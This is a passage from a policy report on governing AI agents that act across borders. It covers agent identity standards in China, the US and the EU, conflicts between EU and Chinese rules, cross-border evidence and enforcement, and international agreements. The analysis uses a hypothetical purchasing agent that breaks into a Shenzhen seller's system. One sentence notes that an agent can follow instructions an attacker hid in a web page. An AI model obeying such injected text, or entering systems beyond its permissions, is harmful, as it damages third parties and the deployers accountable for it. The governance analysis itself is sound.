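The hardest case is a chain of agents. Suppose an employee in Munich tells the purchasing agent to find cheaper bolts. The agent passes the search to a second agent, which hires a third from another company, and the third enters the Shenzhen system. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove, at the third or fourth step, which person had authorised the action. Ideally, each agent would pass on fewer permissions than it had received, but the services along the way have no common vocabulary for checking this. Engineers have drafted a more complete standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which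 sets many of the internet's technical rules, but the security section of the version that Otsuka and colleagues examined contained only the placeholder "TODO Security".

A better identity system would still have limits. An agent that follows instructions an attacker hid in a web page still has valid credentials, and an agent that gets in through a security flaw may never have to show any. Identity standards are most useful for agents that gain access in the ordinary way, such as one that places a mistaken order.

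### Identity codes in China and standards in the United States

China has moved fastest on a national system. On June 26, 2026, its standards authority announced the GB/Z 185-2026 series, seven technical documents on how agents connect (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The documents introduce a domestic Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). More than 70 companies and other organisations helped write them, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026).

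The ministry describes a process that works like this:

1. A registration service verifies the agent, opens an account for it and issues credentials and an identity code that no other agent has.
2. The agent registers a description of its abilities so that others can find it.
3. Two agents check each other's identity before they interact.
4. The registration service can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity.

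These documents are guidance for now. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that the authority plans to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests. A European company might then need a Chinese code for any agent it operates in China. It is less clear whether an agent in Munich that only visits a Chinese website would need one.

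The registration platforms are also at an early stage. Under Article 4 of the Implementation Opinions, in Geopolitechs' translation, officials are to "explore" platforms that would hold information on agents' identities, stated abilities, developers, deployment and compliance certificates.

A related Chinese system would hide the identity of an agent's owner from other businesses but let the state discover it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written by people from the organisations building the system, explains that the Ministry of Public Security holds the owner's verified identity, while the State Information Center holds the link between the owner's pseudonym and the agent. Neither can identify the owner alone, so an investigator must compel both. The paper acknowledges that the separation is institutional, not cryptographic, so a state that can give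 orders to both agencies can always identify the owner. The team planned a public launch in the third quarter of 2026, but it isn't clear that it took place.

The design is interesting because a small company has good reasons not to reveal itself to every platform its agent visits. But the design would help the Shenzhen seller only if the Munich agent had registered. Chinese identities also aren't valid in other countries without mutual recognition, and He and colleagues predict that the agent economy will split between places with different standards for the rule of law.

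The United States prefers standards written by industry. NIST started a programme for agent standards on February 17, 2026, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. CAISI, which leads it, promised to support industry standards, help communities maintain open protocols, and research agent security and identity. The first steps were a request for information on agent security, with responses due on March 9, a paper on agent identity open for comment until April 2, and meetings with particular industries from April. NIST plans to produce voluntary guidelines. By early December the initiative had apparently not produced a finished identity standard, and American companies were still using a mixture of OAuth, MCP, A2A and their own systems.

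The United States and China both want to shape international standards. NIST's announcement includes the goal of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", and SESEC expects China to take its protocols to international standards bodies. Chinese engineers are already active in these bodies. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in May, proposes a way for agents to register and find each other. Most of the people who wrote it work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one works at Huawei. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one was due to expire on November 26 unless renewed.

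A complete split isn't inevitable. Geopolitechs notes that Huawei and Lenovo have joined an industry association for agent standards under the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit. Programmers can also write software that translates between protocols. Trust is harder to establish, because an American bank would still have to decide whether to rely on a Chinese registry, and vice versa.

### A worked conflict between EU and Chinese rules

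Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent following the AI Act's transparency rules may break China's labelling rules, but they don't examine the clauses in detail.

Suppose the Dublin company adds a marketing function that creates product pictures to its agent, and offers it to the public in both the EU and mainland China. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider to give each picture a machine-readable mark showing that an AI made it. China's labelling measures generally require both a visible label and hidden data in the file that includes the service provider's name or code. A file with only the European mark would therefore break the Chinese rule.

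These laws differ but don't conflict, because a company can obey both by putting both marks on one file, though this takes extra work. Companies can also comply with both sets of rules in many of the other cases where people predict a conflict. For example, *Governance by Design* (2026) predicts that the EU's broad reach and Singapore's more experimental approach will conflict over the same agents. But Singapore's framework is voluntary, so a company can always follow the EU's law and whatever Singaporean advice is compatible with it.

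Kurtz and Krawiecka ask the better question of whether governing an AI system in one country creates liability in another. This does happen when authorities demand records from abroad. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data that a foreign court or authority demands, unless an international agreement or another legal ground supports them. If police in Shenzhen ordered the Dublin company to hand over logs that named employees in Munich, the company might have to disobey either the police or European data protection law.

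No international body can settle such a conflict. The company could remove the names, ask the police to send their request through official channels, or keep Chinese customers' records in a separate system. These steps are sensible, but separate systems make it harder to see what an agent did across both markets.

### Getting evidence and money from another country

The Data Security Law could even hinder the seller. If the seller sued in Munich, it might need approval from the Chinese authorities before giving the German court its server records. If they approved the release of only some records, the manufacturer's lawyers could argue that the evidence was incomplete.

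It could sue in Shenzhen instead, where the evidence is and where the judges know Chinese law, but it would have to enforce the judgment in Europe. Germany recognises a foreign judgment in a commercial case only if the other country would generally recognise a German one. German courts have disagreed about whether China meets this test. A Berlin court held in 2006 that it did, and a Saarbrücken court held in 2021 that it did not. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments binds the EU but does not appear to bind China. For a large claim, suing where the defendant has its assets is probably the better choice.

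The Singapore supplier is in a stronger position because it has a contract. If that contract provides for arbitration, the 1958 New York Convention obliges courts in Germany, China, Singapore and the United States to enforce the arbitrators' award, with limited exceptions. The seller in Shenzhen has no agreement with the companies behind the agent, so it has no arbitration clause to use.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which China and the EU signed in October 2025, would oblige its members to help each other collect electronic evidence of serious crimes. It takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. It would help less with accidental break-ins, because the main offences it covers require intent.

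Regulators have an advantage over private claimants here, because they can threaten future sales. If the American developer had no assets in the EU and ignored a fine, the Commission could still restrict its model on the European market. That would put pressure on the developer, but the seller would get none of the fine.

### What international agreements oblige states to do

Governments have signed many texts on AI, but most of these texts do not require anyone to share evidence, accept a test done in another country or compensate a victim abroad.

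Article 12 of China's Implementation Opinions promotes "mutual recognition of certification and testing results", which most naturally means that one Chinese certifier should accept another's results. The sentence is about third-party testing services that help users choose agents, and it names no foreign country or test. It doesn't oblige China to accept a test done in Singapore or Dublin.

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, testing bodies in a country that has a suitable agreement with the EU can assess high-risk systems. But providers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves, without an outside body. Mutual recognition can work for narrower products. Singapore and Germany have recognised each other's security labels for smart consumer devices since 2022. Those labels cover fixed features such as passwords and updates. An equivalent certificate for agents would also have to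 specify the permissions and tools the deployer gives the agent, because its behaviour depends on them.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, reviewed public information on 24 countries up to August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30% shared risk information and cases across borders and held joint exercises, although more than half took part in international bodies and standards work. The first figure combines three different things, so it doesn't show which of them a country lacks. The overall picture, that countries take part in international meetings more than they commit to cross-border arrangements, seems right.

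The network of AI institutes, which doesn't include China, has run joint tests and published areas of agreement on automated evaluations. The network isn't based on a treaty, and a member can stop sharing whenever its government prefers.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. They must make sure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must provide remedies for human rights violations. Each state can choose how to deal with AI risks from private companies. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU have signed, but signing alone doesn't bind them to these duties. A commercial dispute over a break-in would largely fall outside the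 convention.

The OECD's AI principles are a recommendation. Its framework for reporting AI incidents could be more useful because it suggests information that reports from different countries could all include, but it doesn't require anyone to file a report. Nair (2026) reports in *Three Incompatible AI Governance Models Now Have Multilateral Endorsement* that G20 ministers endorsed the American-led Carolina Principles, which favour existing rules for each industry over broad new regulation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a China-led agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference. Neither the Carolina Principles nor the Shanghai agreement appears to create duties for dealing with a particular agent.

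After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could matter more than the larger agreements, since a quick call might keep one country from mistaking an accidental break-in for an attack by the other. But the governments don't appear to have published any terms on which incidents they must report or how quickly. The channel would also be poorly suited to a case like a stolen price list, and neither Germany nor Ireland is part of it.

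### Four answers on who is better placed

**The EU's rules reach agents across borders because companies want EU customers.** *Regulating AI Agents* stresses that the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are established. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the worldwide spread of EU rules the Brussels effect and lists five conditions for it. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to regulate and the will to set strict rules. The rules must also protect people who can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make a different product for each market.

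The EU's market is clearly large enough for its rules to influence companies' products elsewhere. But its capacity to regulate is doubtful, given the AI Office's small staff, and its will to do so has weakened since it postponed the high-risk duties. Agents also make it easier for providers to treat markets differently, because they can switch off a tool for European users. OpenAI released its Operator agent in the United States in January 2025 and left out the EU when it extended the service to many other countries the next month. EU rules are more likely to affect the underlying model worldwide, because training a separate one for Europe would be very expensive. A safety improvement made for the AI Office may therefore benefit everyone.

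**The United States, because most leading developers are there.** *America's AI Action Plan*, which Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio presented for the White House in July 2025, wants the country to export its models, hardware and standards to its allies. The plan is mainly about competition, but it supports an argument about control:

1. Most of the strongest models come from American companies.
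2. Agent providers elsewhere build on those models.
3. A government that can direct the developers can therefore change what agents do everywhere.

The first two premises are largely true, and the June export-control order is good evidence for the third. But Chinese open models are only some months behind, and nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. Controlling the developer also does little about an agent whose provider gave it too many permissions. And a government that acts mainly for its own national security may have little interest in a parts seller in Shenzhen.

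**The argument for China's rules is that China can register and recall agents.** The strongest premise comes from He and colleagues, who argue that monitoring agents, rating their reputation and restricting them are all useful, but that a victim can get a legal remedy only if the harmful action can be reliably traced to a specific person or company. A registry can make this possible, and an authority that can suspend an agent's identity can also stop it from dealing with others. The Opinions add a provision for recalls in sensitive sectors.

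He and colleagues concede that the registered owner may be a front for someone else. Registration also applies only to agents that need access to Chinese services, and a foreign company may refuse to put its customers' identities in a system that the Chinese police can search. Recall wouldn't apply to most purchasing agents, which probably belong in the lighter tier. China's advantage is greatest for agents that operate openly inside its market.

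Singapore's guidance reaches agents that cross borders because it adapts quickly and companies in other countries can adopt it. IMDA launched its framework for agents in January 2026 and had updated it twice by June, while the EU spent much of that period changing the dates of duties it had agreed in 2024. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recommended frameworks of this kind to its clients as a guide to managing risk. No treaty is needed, since a company in Munich can adopt a spending limit without Singapore's permission.

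Fast revision keeps the text of IMDA's framework current, but there is little evidence of how many companies follow it, and careless providers have the least reason to. IMDA can't use the framework to make the Dublin company open its logs or pay the seller. The framework may have some legal effect if companies write it into contracts or courts treat it as evidence of reasonable care, but that depends on another country's law.

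### Four yardsticks

These arguments rely on different ideas of what it means to be well placed, so a fair comparison needs the same tests for each:

- **Reach:** can the country's rules change the behaviour of the model developer, agent provider and deployer when some or all of them are abroad? This includes pressure through market access or supply as well as legal authority.
- **Information:** can the authorities find out which agent acted, who controlled it and why it did what it did, including from records kept in another country?
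- **Speed:** how soon can someone stop a harmful agent, and how soon can the rules change when agents do?
- **Remedy:** can an injured person or business, including one outside the country, get the damage repaired or receive compensation?

Their importance depends on the harm. While an agent is still inside the Shenzhen system, an hour's delay may matter more than a perfect record of who authorised the agent. Six months later, the seller needs evidence and a defendant that can pay. The Singapore supplier already knows who placed its order, so the remedy matters most to it.
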